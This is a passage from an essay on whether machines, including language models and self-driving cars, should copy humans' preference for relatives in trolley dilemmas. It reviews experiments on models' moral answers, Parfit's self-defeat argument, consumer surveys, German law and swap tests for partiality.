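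The evidence that the predictions are accurate is weaker. Four members of the research team judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions ranked those cases in much the same order as the team's judgments. But according to the paper, they judged whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people would report it.

The third question is also ambiguous. The culprit is the witness's sibling ("*their* sibling"), but the model has to answer whether "*you*" report the crime. A model could reasonably answer as an outsider with no tie to the culprit. A human outsider might also report someone else's sibling, so the high reporting rate doesn't show that the model would be impartial if the culprit were its own sibling in the story.

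Later training seems to affect the gap between choice and prediction. Across four versions of an open model called OLMo, which differed in size and final training, the predicted rate at which people would report ranged from 11% to 78%. In one version, the usual gap was reversed, and the predicted rate was higher than the rate at which the model chose reporting as the right action.

### An instruction to be loyal to family

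Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, directly tested how instructions affect models' answers. They gave 14 models 27 cases from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online collection with more than 100 million votes from the public, and required a yes or no answer on whether to pull the lever. The instructions told each model that it was an ethics expert. In nine of the ten conditions, they also named an outlook to guide it, such as utilitarianism, fairness or "familial loyalty".

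| Outlook named in the instructions | Share of answers in favour of pulling the lever |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% |
| None | 66% |
| Safety first | 44% |
| Lawful alignment | 37% |
| Familial loyalty | 31% |

The large fall from 66% to 31% doesn't measure how strongly the models favour relatives. Most of the 27 cases involve no relatives, only things such as lobsters, robots or a painting, so the instruction must have changed many answers that had nothing to do with family. In a case about a bribe, models accepted the money 75% of the time under familial loyalty and never when no outlook was named. Instructions to obey the law or put safety first also made the models reluctant to act.

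A case about a best friend is more informative. The trolley is heading for the friend, and pulling the lever saves him but kills one or more strangers. When the instructions named familial loyalty as the outlook, 81% of the models' answers favoured saving the friend, compared with 13% when they named fairness. When the instructions named no outlook, only two of the 15 model versions listed saved the friend, although 75% of the public voted to. The models' percentages rest on about 15 answers each, but a gap of 68 points is hard to attribute to chance. Ding and colleagues also describe the case inconsistently, with one stranger in a table and five in the text.

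The description of another switch case, which puts "your mother" on the side track, may be wrong. All 15 model versions diverted the trolley onto a stranger, but only six did so in the case listed with the mother. That case is titled "Mercy", and its listed vote has 72% of the public killing their mother, almost the same as the 73% who would kill a stranger. At the farmers' market, only about a third of people would have sacrificed a parent, child or sibling. The voters were probably answering a different question, and it isn't clear which one the models were given.

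### Answers that depend on the wording

A preference for relatives can be hard to separate from a language model's other tendencies. Cheung and colleagues gave models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those from a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

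A second experiment, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however a question was worded, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The people showed no such tendency. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

These biases complicate any trolley test. If a model refuses to divert a trolley onto "your cousin", the cause may be the family relationship, a bias against action or a bias toward answering "no". Asking the same question about a stranger helps, because a constant bias affects both answers. But if the model already refuses 95% of the time for a stranger, replacing the stranger with a cousin can raise the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, by contrast, omission bias would usually work against the relative,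 so it can't explain why the models broke more rules for "your family".

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were also highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models could not be upheld. Sauter and Schirmer partly addressed this problem by averaging over question formats and the order of the options.

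Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small models to reason within one ethical theory at a time and varied the questions about each scenario. In the worst combination of theory and scenario, 78% of the comparisons contained a contradiction, though other combinations had almost none. The questions sometimes stressed different moral tensions, so a few of the apparent contradictions may have been reasonable responses to different questions.

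Models also respond to features that hardly anyone would defend as reasons. In 50,400 trials with nine models, Xu, Zhu and Yan found significant biases in every model when dilemmas mentioned protected attributes, the personal characteristics covered by discrimination law.

### The models behind these results

Developers have released newer models since these experiments.

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
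| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4o; Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7; Gemini 2.5 Pro; Grok-3 and Grok-3 Mini; DeepSeek R1 and V3; Qwen 3 |
| Sauter and Schirmer | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1; Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5; four Llama, four Qwen, three DeepSeek and four Mistral-based models |
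| *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.1 |

We can't assume that newer models behave the same way, or that their answers are closer to human ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models on self-driving car dilemmas and found that updates did not reliably bring a model's answers closer to people's. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it examined how a model weighs one person's good and bad acts and did not vary kinship.

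Letting a model reason at length before answering may not reduce the effect of closeness much. Sauter and Schirmer tried this with two models, and the effect fell from 4.7 to 3.3 points in GPT-5.1 and from 6.1 to 5.1 in Qwen3-8B.

### Kinship, the word "your" or an assigned role

The strongest evidence is that models comply with an assigned role. Most models refused to favour a best friend, but most of them favoured the friend once they were instructed to value familial loyalty. Because the preference came from the instruction, this result doesn't show that the models had copied it from people.

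The 5-point shift in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas is harder to interpret, because no instruction asked for loyalty. Random sensitivity to wording is an unlikely explanation, since it should push some models towards the rule and others away from it, and all 22 moved away on average. But changing "a group of hostages" to "your family" both makes the victims relatives and gives the model a personal connection to them. Some versions also used a best friend instead of a relative, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not control for morally irrelevant changes in wording.

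A language model has no family, so answering a dilemma about "your family" involves some role-playing. Models sometimes object to such questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that two chatbots, given dilemmas written for people, occasionally replied that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences. The researchers then told them to choose anyway.

The crime stories avoid the word "your", yet the models' predictions about people still shifted strongly with closeness. This is good evidence that models have learned the human pattern, but much weaker evidence that they have adopted the preference, because their own choices shifted far less. However, reporting rates were already above 90%, so the norm in favour of reporting may have been too strong for a preference to show.

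A better test would use the switch case and vary the person on the side track: a woman, your dentist, your sister, or the sister of a man named Tom who is holding the lever. If a model protected your dentist as much as your sister, the word "your" would explain the effect. If it advised Tom to spare his sister, it would be applying a view about siblings without playing the role of one. If it protected only your sister, both kinship and the role would matter.

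Even that would leave genetic relatedness (r) untested. The family members in the crime stories are parents, siblings and children, who all normally have an r of 0.5, and Sauter and Schirmer did not separate close relatives from distant ones. Versions of the stories with a cousin, a half-sister and an adopted sister would show whether a model's answers follow r, family roles or neither.

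## What goes wrong when the preference is copied

A machine has no family, so its coefficient of relatedness (r) with everybody is 0. If it copied people's preference for relatives literally, it would treat every lone target as people treat a stranger. For the preference to have any effect, engineers would have to make the machine favor some person's relatives.

### Whose relatives count

Suppose a self-driving taxi must either hit five people or swerve into one. Its developers could program it to spare their own relatives, or those of the passenger, the operator supervising it from a control room, or the owners of the taxi company.

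| Whose relatives the taxi spares | What would happen |
|---|---|
| The owner's | A company has no relatives, so the rule would do nothing. In a private car, it would protect the owner's family even while a friend was borrowing the car. |
| The passenger's | A pedestrian would be safer from one taxi than from the next, depending on who was inside. An empty taxi would favour nobody. |
| The operator's | The protected families would change with every shift. |
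| The developers' | A few families would be safer from every taxi in the fleet. |

These are four different rules, and nobody in the kinship experiments endorsed any of them. The shoppers at the farmers' market answered only about their own relatives. The Chinese participants who expected a self-driving car to favour its owner came closer to endorsing one, but the lone target in their scenario was always a stranger.

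Defining the feature without reference to a particular person doesn't help, because nearly everyone on both tracks is somebody's cousin.

Accepting a job can give someone a reason to favor another person's family, but that reason has limits. If a babysitter can pull only one child out of a pond, she may choose the one in her care, even though they are unrelated. A defender of copying could reply that a machine can take on its user's commitments in the same way, and this does show that engineers can settle whose relatives count. But a chauffeur's job would hardly justify driving into five people to avoid his employer's cousin.

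Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, separate three standards that a designer might use: how a person ought to act in a situation, how a machine ought to act in it, and how a designer ought to program the machine. Engineers need an answer to the third, but participants in the kinship experiments mostly said what they would do themselves, which doesn't match any of the three.

### The missing "ought"

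The case for copying the preference might begin like this:

1. Most people would not divert a trolley onto a close relative.
2. So a machine should not divert a trolley onto its owner's close relative.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object to any argument that infers what a machine should do solely from what people would do. They follow the philosopher Daniel Singer, who holds that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be done. The argument therefore needs another premise that is not purely factual.

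The obvious premise to add is "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they think it is false. People cheat a little, for example, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. People don't even want to share all the values they see in others, because they know others sometimes behave badly.

A designer could respond by copying only good behaviour, but selecting it requires a standard that doesn't come from the people the machine observes. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. To have it copy only well-behaved pedestrians, its trainers would first have to decide what counts as good behaviour. With kinship, trainers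 would likewise have to decide whether sparing a relative is good behaviour, because data on people's choices can't settle that.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, add that the extra premise only moves the problem to a deeper level, because we can ask what facts justify the claim that machines ought to imitate us. This objection is weaker than the others because we can ask the same about any moral premise, including the principles they recommend instead, which they explain only briefly and don't try to defend in detail.

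They also list "in-group favouritism" among the unconscious biases that machines could pick up from human data. But partialists deny that favouring one's own children is a bias, and listing it as one doesn't settle the dispute.

A more plausible premise is that machines ought to act as people, on reflection, believe machines ought to act. This avoids the problem of copying cheats, since few people think machines should cheat. But it requires evidence of what people think machines should do, since a shopper who would spare her own cousin might be appalled by a taxi that spared its owner's cousin. The kidney researchers came closer to this evidence when they asked people which attributes a policy *ought* to consider.

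One could also defend following the majority on democratic grounds, since everyone has to live with these machines. Kim and colleagues answer that voting is a poor guide to what is right, citing a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. This example shows that a majority can be badly wrong, but not that engineers or philosophers should decide instead. When reasonable people disagree, a vote may still be the fairest way to choose a rule, provided that people vote on what every machine should do rather than on what each of them would do for their own family.

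Kim and colleagues propose testing the reasons for an action instead. People acting on a reason must be able to believe that acting on it would still make sense if everyone with the same reason did the same. Suppose a thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with stealing it. If everyone with those reasons did so, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it.

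Someone might want her machine to spare her relatives because that will keep her family safe. Under this test, her reason fails if her family would be in more danger once everybody's machine spared its own owner's relatives.

### When every family's machine spares its own

Derek Parfit thought that ordinary morality about families could have this kind of result. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two parents who are strangers and cannot communicate. Each has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who saves their own child will have one more surviving child. But if both parents do this, only two of the eight children survive. If each had saved the other's children, six would have survived, three in each family.

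Hammerton (2020) explains this problem in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*. A moral theory gives people aims, such as keeping their own children safe. The theory is "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone achieves those aims less well when all follow it successfully than when none do.

Machines that spare relatives would create the same problem. Suppose there are many families of equal size, each with one machine. Once a year, each machine has to choose between one member of its own family on the side track and five people from other families on the main track. Everyone is equally likely to end up in danger. In an average year, each family has one member on its own machine's side track and five on the main tracks of other families' machines.

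The table shows how many members an average family loses each year.

| | Other machines minimize deaths | Other machines spare their own families |
|---|---|---|
| This family's machine minimizes deaths | 1 | 6 |
| This family's machine spares its own family | 0 | 5 |

Whatever the other families do, each family loses one fewer member if its own machine spares relatives. But if every family chooses that setting to protect its relatives, each loses five members a year instead of the one it would lose under an impartial rule.

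The fivefold increase applies only to emergencies in which the lone target is a relative, and these would be rare on real roads. If one emergency in 1,000 were of this kind, and the machines minimized deaths in the other 999, the total would rise from 1,000 deaths to 1,004. The result also depends on equal exposure. A family whose members were often lone targets but seldom among the five could be safer if every machine favoured relatives.

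Parfit did not conclude that parents should stop favouring their children in general. He proposed that when favouring them is self-defeating, everyone should ideally stop, and that each person ought to stop if enough others will. We can work out what "enough" means for the machines. If a share *f* of the other machines minimize deaths, a family whose own machine also minimizes deaths loses:

1 + 5(1 − f) members a year

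This is less than 5 when *f* is above 0.2. So once more than a fifth of the other families have impartial machines, a family with an impartial machine is better off than it would be if every machine spared relatives. It would do better still by cheating, so the families need an agreement or a law.

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Robert Adams (1989) rejects Parfit's criticism of ordinary morality. He denies that a morality fails in its own terms just because everybody's aims would suffer if everybody followed it, and he doubts that ordinary morality has this defect. Parfit had described poor fishermen who each catch as much as they can to feed their children, until the fish run out and all the children go hungry. Adams cites Arthur Kuflik's reply that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to agree on limits and not to exploit one another's restraint. Parfit later accepted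 this point.

These replies may succeed in defending ordinary morality, but they don't justify copying the preference for relatives into machines. If Kuflik is right, ordinary morality requires families to agree on an impartial rule. Parfit's parents can't do this because they can't communicate, but manufacturers and governments can agree on a rule years before any emergency.

Parfit also thought it better on the whole that parents go on loving their children, even if, in extreme cases, this may leave them unable to let one child die to save three other people. This is no reason to build the same preference into a machine, because a machine has no such love, and automating the trolley switch need not make a mother love her son any less.

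### One rule in every machine

A father who has seconds to decide and cannot bring himself to send a trolley into his daughter may be wrong, but we would easily forgive him. Programmers don't have that excuse because, as Chen and Xie point out, they have time, resources and foresight.

Human deciders also differ from one another, which limits the damage. About a third of the farmers' market shoppers would have sacrificed even their closest relatives. If people behaved that way in 100 such emergencies, the number of deaths would be:

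34.3 × 1 + 65.7 × 5 ≈ 363

A machine that followed the majority would spare the relative every time, and 500 people would die, compared with 100 if it minimized deaths. Copying the most common answer would therefore make the machine more partial than the people it learned from.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that people usually weigh a moral principle against others and interpret it loosely, while a powerful machine, or a group of them, may apply it in one exact way. The essay also argues that an engineer who lives by one moral theory need not build machines that follow it. Likewise, an engineer who puts her own children first need not build that preference into a machine.

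A good rule does more good when more machines follow it, so scale is not an objection in itself. Engineers can also correct a bad rule in an entire fleet at once, which nobody can do with human habits. But repetition makes a rule's existing faults more harmful, and the main fault of this rule is that it lets five people die to save one.

Chen and Xie tested whether people judge a programmed decision differently from one made on the spot. They gave 1,002 American adults a story about four miners on a runaway train, which will hit a wall unless somebody diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. One group judged a repairman who made the decision, a second judged a robot, a third judged a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, and a fourth judged the engineers for programming it.

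| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike, but were less willing to accept the sacrifice when the story mentioned the engineers. Acceptance was 13 points lower when they judged what the engineers should program the robot to do than when they judged what the robot should do (p = 0.001). The 8-point gap between the repairman and the engineers is weaker evidence and could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

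Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Participants may have disliked turning a tragic exception into a policy, or they may have objected to letting a machine make the decision at all. The results fit both explanations. If the first is right, ordinary people share the worry about scale, but that isn't a reason to favour impartial machines in particular. The miners were presumably all strangers, so participants were resisting a policy of sacrificing one person to save four. They might resist a policy of sparing relatives just as much, or more.

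The story also didn't say whether the engineers wrote the rule by hand or trained the robot on data. People may hold engineers less responsible for a preference that a computer learned from millions of answers, even though somebody chose to use those answers.

### Cars that people will buy

The best practical argument for some partiality is that people may refuse to buy impartial machines. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans conducted in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

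In the third survey, some of the 259 participants imagined riding with a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but they didn't want to own a car that would make it. Their median likelihood of buying a car that minimized deaths was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different types of car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points as a car for others to have, but only 33 as one to buy themselves.

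The families with machines face the same problem. Each person is safest in a protective car while everybody else drives an impartial one. A law requiring impartial cars could solve this, but participants disliked that idea too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of considering a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that requiring impartial cars could cost lives. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90% of accidents. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country. If everyone switched to self-driving cars, impartial ones would kill 100 people a year and protective ones 110. Suppose also that half of drivers would switch to protective cars, but only a fifth to impartial ones.

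| Cars on sale | Deaths caused by human drivers | Deaths caused by self-driving cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 500 | 55 | 555 |
| Impartial | 800 | 20 | 820 |

With these invented figures, the protective cars are the better policy even for someone who cares only about total deaths. The argument is sound if the difference in sales is real and lasting. But the participants were rating cars that hardly anyone could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that opinions formed so early may not last.

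A car that protects its passengers protects whoever is inside, including a hitchhiker, and needs no information about anybody's family, so it doesn't favour relatives as such. Participants who imagined riding with a relative were also imagining their own deaths, so their answers don't show how much the relative mattered. Nobody asked whether they would buy a car that would hit five other people to avoid their cousin on the pavement. Weak sales of impartial cars might justify some priority for passengers, but they are no reason to build relatedness into the rule.

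### Whether people trust impartial machines

People might also distrust a machine that refused to put family first. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested reactions to moral advice in four studies with 2,604 participants. In one dilemma from the second study, Janet had planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother was lonely and stuck at home after an operation. In another, a man had to choose between an effective malaria charity and a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

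In these dilemmas, 66.9% of participants preferred to help the person who was closer, and 21.9% preferred to do the most good overall. Participants trusted advisers who stressed special duties more than those who recommended the greater good, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. They also trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice.

Participants may simply have trusted advisers who agreed with them. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, they reported that impartial advice about whom to help no longer reduced trust. This result is uncertain because their table lists a very large test statistic beside a p-value of 0.861, and the two cannot belong to the same test. Participants clearly still had some distrust of advisers who recommended killing one person to save more.

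The adviser's role also seems to matter. Myers and Everett describe earlier research in which people thought someone who favoured the greater good over personal ties would make a worse friend but a better political leader. In an experiment with about 23,000 people in 22 countries, participants trusted leaders more when they supported sending medicine wherever it would do the most good than when they supported reserving it for their own citizens first. A machine that helps one person plan her week is more like a friend, while software that controls a city's traffic is more like a public official. If people judge machines by the same standards, they may want the planning assistant to favour its user and the traffic software to be impartial.

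But designers shouldn't treat trust as proof that a rule is good. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people rated an AI as more moral after reading about a large increase in its intelligence, but intelligence alone doesn't make a machine moral. A fleet of cars could win the public's trust by driving very well while following an indefensible rule about whom to hit.

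### Loyalty to a user

An AI assistant would be of little use if it gave its user's interests no more weight than anyone else's. A woman who asks it to find a good school for her son doesn't want it to give the place to a more deserving child. Human lawyers and agents routinely favor their clients in this way. Parfit notes that ordinary morality gives us special obligations to clients, patients and the people we represent, as well as to our children and parents.

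On Adams's account, a lawyer should advance her client's interests largely because she has a duty to keep faith with the client, and she should also respect the client's right to decide. An assistant's loyalty would likewise rest on its role in serving the user and on what the user wants, so shared genes would matter only if the user cared about them.

This also suggests a limit, because a user can't hand over a permission she doesn't have. She may spend her own money and time on her family, so her assistant may do so for her. It can remind her to call her mother, search all night for a cheap flight for her brother, or bargain hard over the price of his car. But it may not endanger strangers to save her brother a wait at a crossing, because she may not do that herself.

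Goods that other people also need fall between these cases. Suppose a clinic has 100 free appointments and 100 patients, each with a loyal assistant. If every assistant tries to book three appointments to give its user a choice and cancels two at the last minute, the first 33 patients take 99 appointments, one more patient gets the last, and 66 get nothing. Because each assistant served its user faithfully, a patient's chance of seeing a doctor has fallen from 100% to 34%. The assistants are like Parfit's fishermen. An assistant's loyalty is legitimate only within rules that keep the system working for everybody, such as one booking per patient.

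Loyalty to a relative at the trolley switch means letting five other people die. Even if a bystander may leave the lever alone to save her sister, a company that installs an automatic switch is in a different position, because it decides in advance who will die. It owes the five people on the track at least as much care as it owes the customer who bought the switch. Its contract with the customer can't cancel that duty, because the five never agreed to it.

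Cases with one life on each side are harder. If a car must hit either its owner's brother or a stranger, one person will die whatever the rule, so favouring the brother doesn't increase the number of deaths. If every family had a car that favoured relatives, the advantages would roughly cancel out, because each family would be safer from its own car and in more danger from everybody else's. But suppose only richer families had one. In 100 emergencies where the car must hit either an owner's relative or someone from a family without such a car, choosing at random would kill about 50 people from each group, while favouring relatives would kill 100 people from families without one. A father at the wheel could defend choosing his son on any of the main accounts of partiality, but a manufacturer that sold the same choice as a feature would be shifting danger from its customers' families onto people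 who could not afford the car.

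## Ways to keep irrelevant features out

A preference for relatives can enter a decision rule through the data, so a carmaker might protect its customers' relatives at other people's expense even after deciding not to. Engineers can remove kinship from the data, test the finished rule for this preference, or change how they collect and correct people's judgments. Lawmakers can also ban certain distinctions.

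### Leaving the feature out

The simplest method is to withhold the feature from the computer. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their descriptions of kidney patients because the algorithm might otherwise have learned to use it. The researchers pointed out that people often have racial and gender biases that they reject and would not want a machine to share.

Freedman and colleagues considered an attribute only if more people said a policy should take it into account than said it should not. Having dependents passed this test by 18 mentions to 5, and a criminal record by 9 to 4, though neither was popular enough to reach the next survey. Participants had to think of the attributes themselves, so a low count may only mean that an attribute didn't occur to them. For example, few people would think to write that a surgeon's cousin should not get priority, even if nearly everyone believes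 it.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a later version of the survey that avoids this problem. The researchers edit people's suggestions, add features that philosophers have proposed, and ask new participants about each one. They then sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial lists. In early results, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Participants disagreed about whether criminal records and the number of dependents should.

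Deleting an irrelevant feature may not remove its influence, because a permitted feature can be a proxy for it, meaning that it carries information about the deleted one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of postal codes, which correlate with race and wealth. Surnames and addresses can also reveal kinship.

Imagine a town of 10,000 people with one ambulance. For years, a dispatcher called Ms Marlow has decided where to send it when two equally urgent calls come in at once. She has 40 relatives in the town. When a relative and an unrelated person both call, she chooses the relative 90% of the time, while two unrelated callers each have a 50% chance. The town trains a program on her decisions and deletes the column showing who is related to her, but keeps the surnames. The town has 40 other people called Marlow, and 20 of them are her relatives. When a Marlow competes with someone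 who has another surname, the records show that the Marlow gets the ambulance this often:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

If the program always chooses the caller Ms Marlow would more likely have chosen, it will send the ambulance to the caller named Marlow every time. It will then favour 20 people who share her surname but aren't related to her, and will no longer favour her 20 relatives with other surnames.

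Adding the address can make the surname a more accurate proxy for relatedness. If six of the related Marlows live on the dispatcher's street and no unrelated Marlows do, the surname and street together identify those six relatives with certainty. The town could delete surnames but has to keep addresses so the ambulance can find the caller. With records from many dispatchers, a single surname would mean little, but a program given both the dispatcher's name and the caller's could learn to compare them.

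A less obvious remedy is to keep the kinship column during training. The program can then learn that unrelated Marlows got the ambulance only 50% of the time, like everybody else, so it gives weight to kinship and none to the surname. When the program is in use, the town tells it to treat every caller as unrelated, and the advantage disappears. This works only if the town has accurate records of who is related to Ms Marlow. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly argue that designers need data on forbidden attributes, such as race and religion, to detect a bias and correct for it. Freedman and colleagues left out race, which makes such checks harder, and they acknowledged that subtler biases could remain.

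### Legal bans

In 2016, the German transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a 14-member commission to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the members included philosophers, lawyers, car company executives and a bishop. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and it names age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

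Germany turned part of this rule into law four years later. The government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), requires a car's accident-avoidance system to provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (in translation) when the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another. The Bundestag, the German parliament, adopted the bill with amendments on 20 May 2021. Sesing (2021) quotes the resulting provision, with this clause unchanged, in conference slides from that autumn.

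Neither text mentions kinship. A court could decide that family ties are personal characteristics, but a manufacturer could argue that being the car owner's cousin is a relation between two people, unlike age or sex, which belong to the pedestrian alone. A legislature could prevent this argument by adding "or relationship to any other person" to the clause.

The requirement is also difficult to enforce. Under the bill, a manufacturer must formally declare to the federal vehicle authority that its car meets the technical requirements, including this one. The car's keeper must store data about accidents and near-accidents, such as position, speed and acceleration. The bill's list of required data does not include how the car classified the people in its path, so investigators might know where the car went but not whether it had recognized someone.

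The commission's rules leave the original trolley question partly open. Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The BMVI report explains the difference by comparing such programming to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone is safer if everyone has it. Similarly, programming a car to minimize casualties could be in everyone's interest if it reduced the risk to each road user equally. The commission still would not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what a car should do when several lives are already in immediate danger.

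The condition of equal risk reduction rules out a car that spares its owner's relatives, since that car makes them safer than other people. But the condition may also rule out a car programmed only to minimize deaths. Someone who usually cycles alone will more often be the one person than one of the five, so she gains less from that programming than people who travel in groups.

A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles contains a ban much like the German one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more general. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard concerns overall safety and doesn't by itself determine whom a car may spare, since a careful and competent driver might well swerve to save her own son.

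### Swap tests

A swap test checks the finished rule. The tester changes who is related to whom, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the decision changes. Let *x* stand for everything else about the situation, and let *k* and *k′* be two different sets of family relationships. A decision rule *f* passes if:

f(x, k) = f(x, k′) for every x, k and k′

Suppose five people are in the path of a car, and the car can swerve into one person instead. The table shows what three rules would do.

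| Rule | Lone target is a stranger | Lone target is the owner's cousin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | Swerve | Swerve | Pass |
| Spare the owner's relatives | Swerve | Stay on course | Fail |
| Never swerve | Stay on course | Stay on course | Pass |

The second rule fails the test because its decision changes when only kinship changes. The third rule passes even though it always lets five people die, so passing the test does not make a rule good.

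The test can also miss proxies for kinship. The ambulance program has no data on who is related to Ms Marlow, so changing only that fact cannot change its decision. It passes even though it sends the ambulance to every caller named Marlow. The tester has to change the surname as well. But she shouldn't change the caller's address to one ten miles away, because travel time is a good reason to send the ambulance elsewhere. Before running the test, she has to decide which features linked to kinship may legitimately affect the decision.

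A tester can find the problem by comparing groups, without having to guess that surnames are the cause. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing how likely a black patient and a white patient are to get a kidney when their other features are equal. When competing with an ordinary caller, Ms Marlow's relatives who share her surname get the ambulance 100% of the time and her other relatives 50%, so her relatives average 75%. Unrelated callers average about 50%, so the program still favours Ms Marlow's family by about 25 percentage points. If the tester compared only people with the same surname, the gap would vanish and she would wrongly conclude that the program was fair.

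Language models need a different version of the test because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. The tester can require the probability of swerving to stay within some small margin, ε:

|P(swerve given x and k) − P(swerve given x and k′)| ≤ ε

Sauter and Schirmer's comparison between strangers and "your family" was in effect a swap test. The models' answers shifted by 5 points on average, so they would fail the test if the allowed margin were smaller than that. Detecting so small a shift in a single dilemma takes many answers. If a model swerves about half the time, 60 answers to each version give a standard error of about 9 points for the difference. Reducing it to 2.5 points, half the size of the shift, would take 800 answers to each version.

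A swap test suits machines that must be impartial between the people they affect, like the car or the ambulance program. Some other machines should fail it. For example, an assistant that reminds its user to call her mother has no reason to remind her to call a stranger's mother.

### Offering a way to treat people equally

Some unwanted preferences may come from the survey's format. Bigman and Gray let participants say that a car should treat the two sides equally, an option missing from the Moral Machine's forced choices.

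Letting people answer that sex shouldn't matter can change a survey's results a lot. Suppose 100 people are asked whether a car should spare a man or a woman. Twenty want it to spare the woman, ten want it to spare the man, and 70 think sex shouldn't matter. If the survey offers only the first two answers, the 70 have to choose one. If 45 of them pick the woman, perhaps out of politeness, 65% of the answers will favor sparing the woman. With the third option, 70% will favor equal treatment.

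The third option may introduce its own error, since some people will choose it only because it sounds fair. A defender of the Moral Machine could also point out that visitors could express indifference over a whole session, for example by always letting the car stay on course. Few people would think to do this, but those who did would have pulled the estimated preferences towards zero.

"Treat them equally" also doesn't tell a car where to go. With one person on each side, the car could stay on course or choose at random. With five people on one side and one on the other, equal treatment might mean counting each life the same and saving the five, or giving both sides an equal chance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's kidney survey gave participants a more definite third option, flipping a coin. When someone flips it for patients aged 40 and 42 but not for patients aged 30 and 70, the researchers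 learn how large an age difference has to be before it matters to that person.

A survey about kinship could likewise ask whether a car should spare its owner's cousin, spare a stranger, or ignore the relationship.

### Asking from behind a veil of ignorance

Another approach is to have people imagine that they don't know which person in the dilemma they will be. The American philosopher John Rawls called this a veil of ignorance and used it to choose principles for a whole society. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied it to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Participants first said what they would want behind the veil, then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma. This made them more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall, including in a policy decision about self-driving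 cars.

The reasoning is easy to follow in the switch case. Imagine having an equal chance of being any of the six people on the tracks:

- If the decider diverts the trolley, the chance of dying is 1/6, or about 17%.
- If the decider does nothing, it is 5/6, or about 83%.

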